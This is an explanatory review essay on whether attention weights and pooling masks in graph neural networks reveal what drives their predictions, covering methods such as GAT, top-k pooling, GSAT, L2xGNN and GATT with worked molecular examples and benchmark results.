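# Do attention and pooling masks in graph neural networks show what drives a prediction?

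## What attention and pooling masks are, and what it takes for one to explain a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are the nodes, the bonds are the edges, and each atom's features record which element it is. Researchers also apply GNNs to proteins, social networks and citation networks.

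Many GNNs compute a score for every node or every edge. Attention layers use these scores to give some neighbours more weight than others, and some pooling layers use them to keep a few nodes and drop the rest. A set of scores used in this way is a mask. The network produces the mask while making its prediction, so it is available without extra computation, and it looks like an explanation. But if a network labels a molecule toxic and gives three atoms the highest scores, whether those atoms are the reason for the label depends on how the scores arise and on what the rest of the network does with them.

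### From a graph to a label

Most work on this subject concerns graph classification, which means giving one label to a whole graph. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) uses solubility as an example. A molecule that contains a hydroxy group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen, written –OH) often dissolves in water, so the –OH is the part of the graph that indicates the label "soluble". If a mask explains a good solubility model's prediction, we would hope to find high scores on the –OH.

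A GNN gets from the graph to the label by message passing, a repeated step in which each node collects its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own. Bianchi and Lachi (2023), in *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, write one round as

$$x_v^{l} = \text{COMBINE}\big(x_v^{l-1},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{x_u^{l-1} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

Here $x_v^{l}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $l$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE can be as simple as a sum. After the last round, a readout step sums, averages or takes the maximum of all the node vectors to produce the output for the whole graph.

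Each round adds information from more distant nodes to a node's vector. Propanol, with its hydrogens left out, is a chain of four atoms, C1–C2–C3–O. After one round, the oxygen's vector contains some information about C3. After two rounds it also contains some about C2, and after three, some about the entire molecule. *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling* (Ying et al., 2018) puts the usual number of rounds between two and six. In a small molecule, a late layer's score for "the oxygen" is therefore a score for a vector that may contain information about the whole molecule.

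### Attention over neighbours

Simple GNNs give neighbours equal weight, or weights that follow from the shape of the graph alone. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, made the network compute the weights from the nodes' vectors. For a node $i$ and a neighbour $j$ with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, the layer first computes a raw score:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{T}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)$$

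Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $a$. The sign $\|$ means that the layer joins the two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. A softmax then turns the raw scores around node $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, and the weights go into a weighted sum:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

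The function $\sigma$ is a further nonlinearity, and in this design $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself. Suppose the raw scores at C2 in propanol are 2 for C3, 1 for C2 itself and 0 for C1. The softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so C3 contributes about two thirds of the sum that forms C2's new vector, ignoring differences in the sizes of the vectors.

These weights rank the neighbours of one node against each other. The formula does not compare an edge into C2 with an edge into the oxygen at the end of the chain, which has fewer neighbours to share the total. Each edge also has several weights. Veličković and colleagues found that training was more stable with several attention mechanisms, or heads, running side by side, and each head in each layer gives the same edge its own weight. Their paper suggested exploring whether analysing the weights could help interpretability, as it had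 in machine translation. Miao and colleagues later identified these multiple weights as a central obstacle, because it is hard to combine them, over an irregular graph, into one judgement about which parts matter. They also distinguish this normalised attention from the unnormalised kind used in their own masks, where each weight is set independently between 0 and 1 and the total is not fixed.

### Top-k pooling, with numbers

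Pooling shrinks the graph between rounds of message passing. In top-k pooling, which Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, introduced, the layer holds a trained vector $p$ and scores each node by projecting the node's vector $x_i$ onto it:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i \cdot p}{\|p\|}$$

It keeps the $k$ nodes with the largest $y_i$, discards the others along with their edges, and multiplies each remaining node's vector by $\text{sigmoid}(y_i)$, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because graphs differ in size, the designer often fixes the fraction of nodes to keep instead of $k$.

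We can return to propanol, with $p = (3, 4)$, $k = 2$ and an invented two-number vector for each atom. The length of $p$ is 5 and the oxygen's vector is (2, 1), so the oxygen's score is (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2.

| Atom | Vector | Projection | Sigmoid | Kept? | Vector passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes | (1.76, 0.88) |
| C3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.55 | no | none |
| C2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.73 | yes | (0.73, 0.37) |
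| C1 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | 0.27 | no | none |

Choosing the top two is all-or-nothing, so no training signal can flow back through that step to $p$. Multiplying by the sigmoid at the end makes $p$ trainable because the output then depends smoothly on the scores.

In the example, the two surviving atoms, O and C2, have no bond between them because pooling removed C3, the atom that joined them. Gao and Ji foresaw that such gaps would stop messages from travelling in later rounds, so they link nodes that were up to two steps apart before the pooling. This joins O to C2, since both were bonded to C3. They also place a message-passing layer before every pooling layer, so the vectors that the pooling layer scores already contain some information about neighbouring atoms.

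Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, pointed out that top-k pooling is a form of attention. Attention over nodes multiplies each node's vector $X_i$ by a coefficient $\alpha_i$ and passes on the result, $Z_i = \alpha_i X_i$, for every node. Top-k pooling can be written the same way:

$$Z_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i X_i & \text{if node } i \text{ is among those kept} \\ \text{absent} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

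With the sigmoids in the table as coefficients, node attention would pass on the same vectors as top-k for O and C2. The only difference is that it would also pass on (−0.55, 0.55) for C3 and (0.27, −0.54) for C1, which top-k leaves out. Knyazev and colleagues' version uses a softmax to make the coefficients sum to one, which changes the numbers but not the structure. Leaving a node out is more drastic than giving it a score of zero, because the next layer adds a constant to every vector, so a zeroed node still sends something to its neighbours.

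This link lets arguments about attention carry over to pooling. Knyazev and colleagues thought the pooled version had an advantage as an explanation at the input layer, "since the network makes a decision only based on pooled nodes". In the appendix they cautioned that in deeper layers a node's score stands for the importance of its whole neighbourhood and is harder to interpret.

### Pooling that groups nodes instead of ranking them

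Many pooling layers produce nothing that one could read as an importance score. Torch Geometric Pool, a software library that Abate, Marisca and Bianchi (2025), in *Torch Geometric Pool*, describe, offers 20 pooling methods, and a good number of them merge nodes into clusters. The best known is DiffPool, which Ying and colleagues introduced. One GNN computes a vector for every node, giving a matrix $Z$. A second GNN computes an assignment matrix $S$ with one row per node and one column per cluster, and a softmax makes each row sum to one. The smaller graph then has vectors $X'$ and connections $A'$, where $A$ is the matrix of connections in the original graph:

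$$X' = S^{T} Z, \qquad A' = S^{T} A S$$

Suppose DiffPool sorts propanol's atoms into two clusters and gives the oxygen the row (0.9, 0.1) and C1 the row (0.1, 0.9). These numbers record which cluster each atom goes to, not how important the atom is. Later layers determine whether one cluster matters more to the label, and $S$ does not record that. Ying and colleagues call their clusters interpretable, by which they mean that the clusters match recognisable communities in the graph. That is a claim about how the graph divides into parts.

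*Understanding Pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (Grattarola, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) describes every pooling method as selecting which original nodes feed each new node, reducing each selection to one vector, and connecting the results. In DiffPool's selection step every node contributes, whereas in top-k an unselected node contributes nothing. Top-k methods differ mostly in how they compute the score. SAGPool, for instance, uses a small GNN in place of the projection. Bianchi and Lachi count the discarding of nodes against top-k. They construct two graphs that message passing can tell apart but that top-k pooling turns into the same smaller graph, whatever projection it has learned. The discarding also makes top-k tempting as an explanation, because a discarded part of the graph seems unable to have affected the prediction.

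### Extractor and classifier

Self-explainable GNNs build the whole model around that idea. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write such a model as

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ reads the whole graph $G$ and outputs a subgraph, which serves as the explanation. The part of $G$ that the mask leaves out is called the complement. The classifier $g$ takes the subgraph and outputs the label. The model therefore computes the subgraph as part of making its prediction, whereas post-hoc explainers search for one after a model has been trained.

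In GSAT, for example, the model of Miao and colleagues, a GNN first computes a vector for every node. A small network then uses the vectors of each edge's two endpoints to compute a probability for that edge. During training, the model randomly keeps or drops each edge separately, using this probability of keeping it, and the classifier works on the resulting graph. Edges whose probability ends up close to 1 form the explanation. The extractor and the classifier share one GNN apart from their last layers, so they are less separate than the formula suggests.

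A soft mask has scores anywhere between 0 and 1, and it weakens the low-scored parts without removing them. An edge with a score of 0.2 still carries messages, at a fifth of their strength. A hard mask keeps some nodes or edges and removes the others. A soft mask can look hard in a plot. If the plotting tool draws only edges with scores above 0.5, the picture omits edges that the classifier did receive. Azzolin and colleagues use "hard" a little more loosely, for extractors that output only two values, 1 and a lower number that is zero in only some models.

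In either case, the formula limits what reaches $g$ but does not limit the extractor $e$, which has access to the complete graph when it selects what to pass on.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model relied on, and plausible if it matches a person's judgment, or a known correct answer, about what should matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for models that process language and complained that many papers blur it. They illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would be better off with no explanation than with one that seems sensible but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

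The same can happen with propanol. Suppose a network has learned only to classify small molecules as soluble and large ones as insoluble. It predicts that propanol is soluble, and its mask highlights the oxygen. A chemist would approve, because the –OH group is the textbook reason for propanol's solubility. But replacing the –OH with a carbon group of about the same size leaves the prediction unchanged, while keeping the –OH and lengthening the carbon chain to twenty atoms changes it to "insoluble". The mask is plausible but unfaithful. A mask that spread its scores evenly over all four atoms would have been more faithful but less plausible.

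Those two substitutions correspond to the two properties researchers usually use to judge faithfulness. An explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph doesn't change the prediction, and necessary if changing the explanation itself does. The highlighted oxygen is neither sufficient nor necessary.

A mask can also be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Ethylene glycol has two –OH groups. If a network predicts "soluble" whenever it finds at least one, a mask on a single group is sufficient, since the rest of the molecule can change freely, but it is not necessary, because the other group would give the same prediction. If the network instead requires two groups, the same mask is necessary but not sufficient. A ranking of atoms by score cannot express either rule. Jacovi and Goldberg note that reading scores as a heat map assumes that the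 parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they report without endorsing. A large mask can also be trivially sufficient, since a mask that covers the entire graph leaves nothing outside it to change.

The result of a faithfulness test may depend on whether the tester deletes the complement, removes edges at random, or swaps in the complement of another graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that the existing measures are not interchangeable, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a method may be faithful enough for one task and not for another.

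They also warn that a model's design doesn't prove it is interpretable. The claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as an explanation produced from outside the model. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested three self-explainable designs on four datasets. No model was consistently faithful across the datasets, and in many cases a random subgraph of the same size scored about as well as the model's own explanation, or better. The work was preliminary, and two of the three designs explain by comparing the input with stored examples instead of masking it. The results therefore show that faithfulness can be tested by experiment, but they don't settle whether masks are faithful.

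Researchers disagree about whether the masks that attention and pooling produce show what drives a GNN's prediction. Miao and colleagues argue that they do when the model is built and trained so that the classifier receives only what the mask lets through. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) argues that raw attention weights are misleading, but that they explain the prediction once they are traced along every path from an edge to the node whose label the network predicts. Azzolin and colleagues take the opposing view that a model can use its choice of mask to pass the label to the classifier, while highlighting nodes that have nothing to do with how it worked the label out.

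## The case that a mask explains because the classifier sees only what it keeps

In a model of the form $f(G) = g(e(G))$, the classifier $g$ receives only the subgraph that the extractor $e$ selects. If $e$ selects the same subgraph from two molecules, $g$ must give both the same label, however much the molecules differ elsewhere. The selected subgraph must therefore contain everything the classifier used, which is the main argument for reading masks as explanations.

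The argument is strongest for pooling at the input layer, and Knyazev and colleagues made an early version of it for that case in 2019. Suppose a top-k layer scores propanol's atoms before any message passing and keeps only the oxygen. Each atom's vector encodes only its element, so its score depends only on its element. Given an alcohol with a chain of twenty carbons, the layer would keep an identical oxygen vector. Later layers could not tell the two molecules apart, so the network could not be sorting molecules by size.

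Post-hoc explainers offer no such guarantee. They look for a subgraph that reproduces the output of a network trained on whole graphs, which may respond oddly to fragments that were not in its training data. Miao and colleagues observed a related problem on Mutag, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Two explainers, PGExplainer and GraphMask, found good subgraphs in their first five to ten passes through the data, but further training made their explanations much worse even as it lowered their loss. A classifier trained together with an extractor learns from selected subgraphs from the start.

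### How GSAT uses noise to find the important edges

GSAT, short for Graph Stochastic Attention, is the leading example of a model built on this argument. Its random dropping of edges during training has a simple form:

$$\alpha_{uv} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{uv}), \qquad A_S = \alpha \odot A$$

Here $p_{uv}$ is the probability that the extractor gives to the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, and the draw $\alpha_{uv}$ is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the connection matrix $A$ by these draws, entry by entry, gives the connections of the sampled graph $G_S$. Gradients can't pass through a strict 0-or-1 draw, so GSAT uses a smooth approximation during training. An edge with a probability of 0.7 is present in about seven passes out of ten, so the classifier reliably receives only the edges whose probability is close to 1.

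The training goal comes from a principle called the information bottleneck:

$$\max\ I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

$I(a;b)$ is the mutual information between $a$ and $b$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent. The term $I(G_S;Y)$ rewards sampled graphs that reveal the label $Y$. The term $I(G_S;G)$ is a charge for everything the sampled graph reveals about the original, and $\beta$ sets the price. Neither quantity is practical to compute directly, so Miao and colleagues replace each with a bound and minimise the following loss, leaving out a constant:

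$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y \mid G_S)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{edges}} d(p_{uv})\Big]$$

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary classification loss. It is large when the classifier, given the sampled graph, assigns a low probability to the correct label. The part after it adds up a penalty $d$ for every edge, which grows as the edge's probability $p$ moves away from a fixed number $r$:

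$$d(p) = p\,\ln(p/r) + (1-p)\,\ln\big((1-p)/(1-r)\big)$$

By default $r$ is 0.7, so the penalty on one edge is 0 at a probability of 0.7, about 0.36 at a probability of 1, and about 1.20 at a probability of 0. An edge that doesn't help classification should therefore settle near 0.7, and the penalty does not make the subgraph small. Miao and colleagues wanted to avoid a size limit because the parts that matter vary widely in size. For example, the groups they list as making a molecule insoluble include a single chlorine atom and a group with ten carbons.

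A synthetic dataset called BA-2Motifs shows why the noise should single out the right edges. Each graph has a random base with one of two small shapes attached, and the shape determines the label. One shape is a ring of five nodes, and the other is a "house", a square with a triangle on top, which is the same ring with one extra edge across it. If that extra edge has a probability of 0.7, it is missing in about three passes out of ten, and in those passes an otherwise complete house looks exactly like a ring. The classifier then makes mistakes, which raises the classification loss. Raising the edge's probability to 1 prevents these mistakes but adds a penalty of $0.36\beta$. Doing the same for an edge in the random base adds the same penalty without reducing the classification loss. After training, the user ranks the edges by probability, and the edges of the shape should rank highest.

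Miao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the correct subgraph is an optimal solution. Leaving aside random errors in the labels, suppose that each graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label, and that the label in turn determines $G_S^*$. They rewrite the training goal as

$$(1-\beta)\,I(Y;G) - (1-\beta)\,I(G;Y \mid G_S) - \beta\, I(G;G_S \mid Y)$$

$I(Y;G)$ does not depend on the choice of subgraph. $I(G;Y \mid G_S)$ is zero if the rest of the graph adds no information about the label once the subgraph is known. $I(G;G_S \mid Y)$ is zero if the subgraph adds no information about the graph beyond what the label already provides. $G_S^*$ makes both terms zero, so no other subgraph can do better for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

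The assumption is demanding. Both –OH and –NH₂ groups make molecules soluble, so the label "soluble" does not determine which group is present. The proof also allows ties, because any rule that assigns one fixed subgraph to each label makes the same two terms zero, even if the subgraph is unrelated to the reason for the label.

### GSAT's scores in 2022 and 2026

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on datasets in which the important edges are known. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen important edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random scores give 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. In Mutag, the important parts are the –NO₂ and –NH₂ groups. MNIST-75sp contains images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and the important nodes are those on the digit.

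Spurious-Motif is a harder test. The label depends on an attached shape, as in BA-2Motifs, but during training the type of base graph matches the shape with probability $b$, so a model can partly predict the label from the base. In the test data the match is random. The competitors were three post-hoc explainers and two models with built-in masks, IB-subgraph and DIR.

| Dataset | Best competitor (AUC, %) | GSAT | GSAT starting from a trained GNN |
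|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 92.5 (GraphMask) | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| Mutag | 91.0 (IB-subgraph) | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| MNIST-75sp | 73.1 (GraphMask) | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 78.2 (DIR) | 78.5 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 77.7 (DIR) | 74.1 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 72.3 (PGExplainer) | 72.0 | 83.6 |

These were large gains in 2022, though on Spurious-Motif GSAT clearly outperformed other methods only when it started from a trained network. When Miao and colleagues removed the noise by replacing the random draws with fixed weights equal to $p_{uv}$, AUC on Spurious-Motif fell by 17 to 20 points. The drop was only 4 to 11 points when the model used PNA, a more expressive GNN, so the benefit of the noise depends partly on the GNN.

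In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated GSAT alongside three other models with built-in masks. GSAT scored 99.3% on BA-2Motifs, close to the original result, and 99.0% on the Mutagenicity dataset. It scored 98.4% on 3MR and 90.7% on Benzene, two molecular datasets where the important part is a ring of atoms. But an attention mask trained with the classification loss alone also reached 99.3% on BA-2Motifs, so that dataset no longer distinguishes the methods. GSAT's advantage over that mask was about one point on 3MR and seven points on both Benzene and Mutagenicity.

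Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, call Spurious-Motif one of the most challenging benchmarks in the field. For GSAT with its standard GNN, they repeat the 2022 figures, so their table is not an independent check. With a different GNN, they report 77%, 75% and 72% for the three values of $b$, about the same as the 2022 figures.

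Both 2026 papers also feed a model's masked graph back into the same model. If the mask had kept everything the extractor relied on, the second set of scores should match the first. Tai and colleagues found that on BA-2Motifs the important edges kept their scores in all four models, while some of the unimportant ones changed. They attribute this to edges that have no strong signal of their own and score high or low because of the edges around them. Lowering the scores of unstable edges improved AUC for every model on every dataset, and raised GSAT's result on Benzene from 90.7% to 92.2%. So even when a mask ranks most edges correctly, some high scores are by-products of message passing.

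All these AUC figures measure plausibility, because they compare the mask with the parts expected to matter. They are evidence of faithfulness only if the argument about what the classifier receives is correct.

### Removing the unselected edges

GSAT makes unimportant edges unreliable but doesn't always remove them. *L2xGNN* (Serra and Niepert, 2022) is stricter. One GNN computes a vector for each node, and the weight of an edge is the inner product of the vectors at its two ends. An algorithm then selects a fixed share of the edges. One version takes the heaviest edges. Another starts from the heaviest edge and keeps adding the heaviest edge that touches the selection, so that the result is connected. Selected edges get the value 1 and all others get 0, and every layer of a second GNN passes messages only along the selected edges.

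This selection is all-or-nothing, like top-k pooling, so the training signal cannot pass through it directly. Instead, L2xGNN runs the selection algorithm twice, once with the current weights and once with weights shifted in the direction that should reduce the loss. The training procedure uses the difference between the two subgraphs to determine which edge weights to raise and which to lower.

Serra and Niepert call a subgraph a faithful explanation if it is significantly smaller than the input and "only its structure" enters message passing. Their model satisfies this definition by design. They distrust the usual alternative of rewiring the graph and comparing predictions, because rewiring a molecule's bonds can produce a chemically different molecule.

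L2xGNN masks only the graph's structure, removing edges but keeping all the nodes. If it selected only the bond between C1 and C2 in propanol, the oxygen would exchange no messages, but its features would still enter the readout, which combines all the nodes. The classifier could therefore detect the oxygen even though a drawing of the selected edges would leave it out.

With a standard GNN called GIN, removing edges kept average accuracy on six datasets within about one percentage point of the same network without a mask. On BA-2Motifs, the connected version selected 90% of the important edges, but only about half of the edges it selected were important. This is partly because Serra and Niepert chose the share of edges to keep from values between 40% and 70%, so when the important shape is small, the mask always includes other edges too. They also used the masks to diagnose a network that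 reached only 67% accuracy on BA-2Motifs. They found that most of its correct predictions were associated with the ring shape, which suggests that it had not learned to tell the two shapes apart.

*Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced GISST, an earlier and simpler model that learns an importance probability for each edge and each node feature while it learns to predict. A sparsity penalty pushes these probabilities down, so only the edges and features that help the prediction should keep high values. GSAT's penalty instead pulls edge probabilities towards 0.7, and Miao and colleagues found that this gave better explanations than a sparsity penalty on Spurious-Motif.

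### Brain regions and fluid flows

Scientists already use pooling scores to draw conclusions about the systems they study. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Influential nodes in Brain Networks via Self-Supervised Graph-Transformer*, looked for the most influential regions of the human brain. They divided the brain surface into 148 regions and made each one a node, with nerve fibres between regions as edges and correlations in brain activity as node features. Eight kinds of scan from each of 98 people gave them 784 graphs.

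Kang and colleagues' network compresses each graph and then reconstructs its node features. A pooling layer in the middle, modelled on top-k pooling, scores the regions and replaces the vectors of the lower-scoring half with a single shared placeholder. A decoder then rebuilds the features from what remains, taking the role that the classifier has in other models. Kang and colleagues treat each region's score as its contribution to the reconstruction and call the top 20% the influential nodes. They identified 56 such regions across the eight experiments.

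They support the choice with evidence from outside the model. High-scoring regions take part in more functional networks, have longer fibre connections and are more central. Depending on the experiment, between 57% and 84% of them belong to the "rich club", a set of highly connected regions identified in earlier research. This is good evidence that the scores pick out well-connected regions, but weaker evidence about what the decoder relied on, because the encoder applies attention across all 148 regions before the pooling layer scores them. The vector of a retained region can therefore contain information from regions that the layer then masks.

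*Multiscale Graph Neural Network Autoencoders for Interpretable Scientific Machine Learning* (Barwey, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) applies top-k pooling to simulated fluid flowing over a step. Each point of the simulation's mesh is a node, and the network has to reconstruct the fluid's velocity everywhere from a small fraction of the points, for example one in sixteen. Barwey and colleagues map the retained points back onto the physical space and call the result a masked field. The retained points change with the flow, and they use the maps to identify flow features that matter for the reconstruction. They describe this as "built-in interpretability".

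The bottleneck in this model is real, because the decoder fills the positions of discarded points with zeros before rebuilding the flow. But the network performs several rounds of message passing, over both short and long distances, before pooling. A masked field therefore shows where the network stored the information it needed, which may have come from elsewhere in the flow.

### The two premises

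A mask can explain a prediction in this way only if nothing it removes reaches the classifier. Pooling at the input layer can meet this condition, but the other designs meet it only in part. Tai and colleagues report a mask size of 74% for GSAT on BA-2Motifs, where a lower figure means a more concise mask. This fits the pull towards 0.7 and suggests that much of the graph still reaches the classifier.

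The extractor must also not signal the answer through its choice of subgraph. An extractor that has read the whole molecule could select the oxygen whenever it predicts that the molecule is soluble, and a carbon whenever it predicts that it is not. A classifier that had learned this code could give the right label from the selected atom alone. It would use nothing outside the mask, as the argument requires, but the mask would not show how the model reached the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT and several similar models can reach the lowest possible error in this way.

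## The case that attention explains once it is traced through every layer

Ordinary attention weights need a different defence from pooling masks, because an attention layer weakens some messages but removes none. The defence is that the weights determine how much of each message enters each sum, so following them through every layer should let us work out how much each edge contributed to the output. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, by Shin, Li and colleagues, turns this idea into a method called GATT and attributes attention's poor record to how researchers had combined the weights.

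### Averaging over layers and heads

A graph attention network (GAT) with three layers and eight heads gives every edge 24 weights. Since the 2019 paper that introduced GNNExplainer, researchers have usually averaged these weights into one score per edge, mostly as a baseline for new explainers.

Averaging attention across layers can make an edge look more important than it is. Suppose we want to explain C2's final vector in a two-layer GAT on propanol, and C1 gives the message from C2 a weight of 0.9 in both layers. The average for this edge is 0.9, but the second-layer message goes into C1's final vector, so it doesn't affect C2's. The first-layer message can reach C2 only as part of C1's vector, which has a weight of just 0.09 in C2's final vector if C2's second-layer weights are the ones computed earlier.

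The average is also the same whichever node we are explaining. The edge from C2 to C1 would keep its score of 0.9 in an explanation of the oxygen, even though it cannot affect the oxygen within two layers.

### The dispute over text models

Much of the doubt about attention comes from research on text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify documents, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention on each word with how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and with how much the output changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlation with the first measure was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, or searched for very different weights, and often found that the prediction barely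 changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the second test because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter first made all the weights equal, which on one set of news articles lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. They set such datasets aside, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also measured how much attention varies between training runs, and trained complete networks to produce alternative weights. They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with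 equal weights.

When Jain and Wallace's network encoded each word separately, instead of together with the words around it, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. When the network encodes words together, a weight on "waste" applies to a vector that also contains information about the rest of the sentence. Message passing in a graph network creates the same problem from the second layer onwards.

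Attention still has a mixed reputation in graph research. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) calls its value as an explanation contested, and *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that the weights are unreliable. *Graph Neural Networks for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) uses attention as a proxy for information flow between nodes, but not as proof of causal influence.

### Following the weights back from the target

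GATT starts at the target, the node whose output we want to explain, and works backwards. The target's final vector is a weighted sum of messages from its neighbours and from itself. Each message comes from a vector that was itself a weighted sum one layer earlier. Tracing all these sums back to the input gives the computation tree, which has the target at its root and can contain the same edge several times.

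Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer GAT and a target they number 27. The edge from node 40 to node 27 appears twice in the tree:

- In the second layer, node 40's message goes straight into node 27's final vector, with a weight of 0.25.
- In the first layer, node 40's message enters node 27's intermediate vector with a weight of 0.9. Node 27 then passes that vector to itself with a weight of 0.25, so the contribution is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

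GATT adds the two contributions:

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

Averaging would give 0.575, because it counts the first-layer weight of 0.9 without the later reduction.

To write the general rule, let $\alpha^{m}_{i \to j}$ be the weight in layer $m$ of the message from node $i$ to node $j$. For a network with $L$ layers and a target $v$, the score of the edge is

$$\phi^{v}_{i \to j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \alpha^{m}_{i \to j}\, P_m(j \to v)$$

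Here $P_m(j \to v)$ is the share of $j$'s vector that reaches the target $v$ after layer $m$. We calculate it by multiplying the weights along each route from $j$ to $v$ through the remaining layers and adding the products. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the share is 1 if $j$ is the target and 0 otherwise. For the edge from C2 to C1 in propanol, with C2 as the target, the rule gives 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.08, instead of the average of 0.9.

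Shin and colleagues explain a label for a whole graph by treating each node as a target in turn and adding up the scores, which matches a readout that sums the node vectors. GATT needs no training of its own. On the Arxiv citation network, it scored the edges for 10,000 target nodes in about 15 minutes, whereas PGExplainer took almost 15 hours.

The rule uses only the weights, not the messages, so a long message vector and a very short one get the same credit if their weights are equal. The scores are also never negative, so a message that counts against the predicted label looks the same as one that supports it.

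### Predicting what happens when attention changes

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues picked 100 target nodes at random in each of seven datasets. For every edge that could affect a target, they reduced the attention on that edge and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell. They then correlated these drops with the edges' scores. They also computed an AUC for changed predictions, which is the chance that an edge whose reduction changes the predicted label scores higher than one whose reduction doesn't.

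The table gives results for two-layer networks on Cora, a set of 2,708 papers linked by citations. GATv2 is a later version of GAT that computes the raw attention scores with a different formula.

| Model | Measure | GATT | Averaging | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Correlation with fall in probability | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| GAT | AUC for changed predictions | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
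| GATv2 | Correlation with fall in probability | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GATv2 | AUC for changed predictions | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For two-layer GATs, tracing the attention weights with GATT gives much higher correlations than averaging them. Across the datasets, the correlations range from 0.69 to 0.88 for GATT and from 0.08 to 0.37 for averaging.

Both steps of the method matter. When Shin and colleagues left out the multiplication by later weights, the correlation for a three-layer GAT on the citation network Pubmed fell from 0.85 to 0.42. When they kept the multiplication but averaged an edge's appearances instead of adding them, the correlation for a two-layer GAT on another citation network, Citeseer, fell from 0.85 to 0.48.

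They averaged the heads within each layer before tracing. This partly answers Miao and colleagues' objection that many weights per edge are hard to combine, but the correlation often fell as the number of heads grew. For the three-layer GAT on Pubmed, it dropped from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight.

The evidence for graph classification is weaker. On Mutag, GATT reached an AUC of 0.87 for changed predictions, while averaging scored 0.47, slightly worse than random. On a dataset of contacts between people in a hospital, GATT scored 0.60 and averaging 0.57.

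Shin and colleagues also tested plausibility on synthetic graphs with known correct explanations. In the Infection dataset, some nodes are infected, and the label of every other node is its distance from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path between the two. With a three-layer GAT, GATT identified the edges on this path with an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.879 for averaging and 0.947 for the best of seven post-hoc explainers. On BA-Shapes, where the correct edges belong to small house shapes, GATT reached 0.959 and averaging 0.798, but FastDnX, a post-hoc explainer, reached 0.992.

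### Why the result is weaker for GATv2

A correlation of 0.10 means that GATT's scores are only weakly related to the size of an edge's effect in GATv2. The AUC can still be high because it depends only on whether the edges that change the prediction rank above the others. Shin and colleagues consider the AUC the more important measure in practice. It supports the narrower claim that traced attention can find the edges that would flip a prediction.

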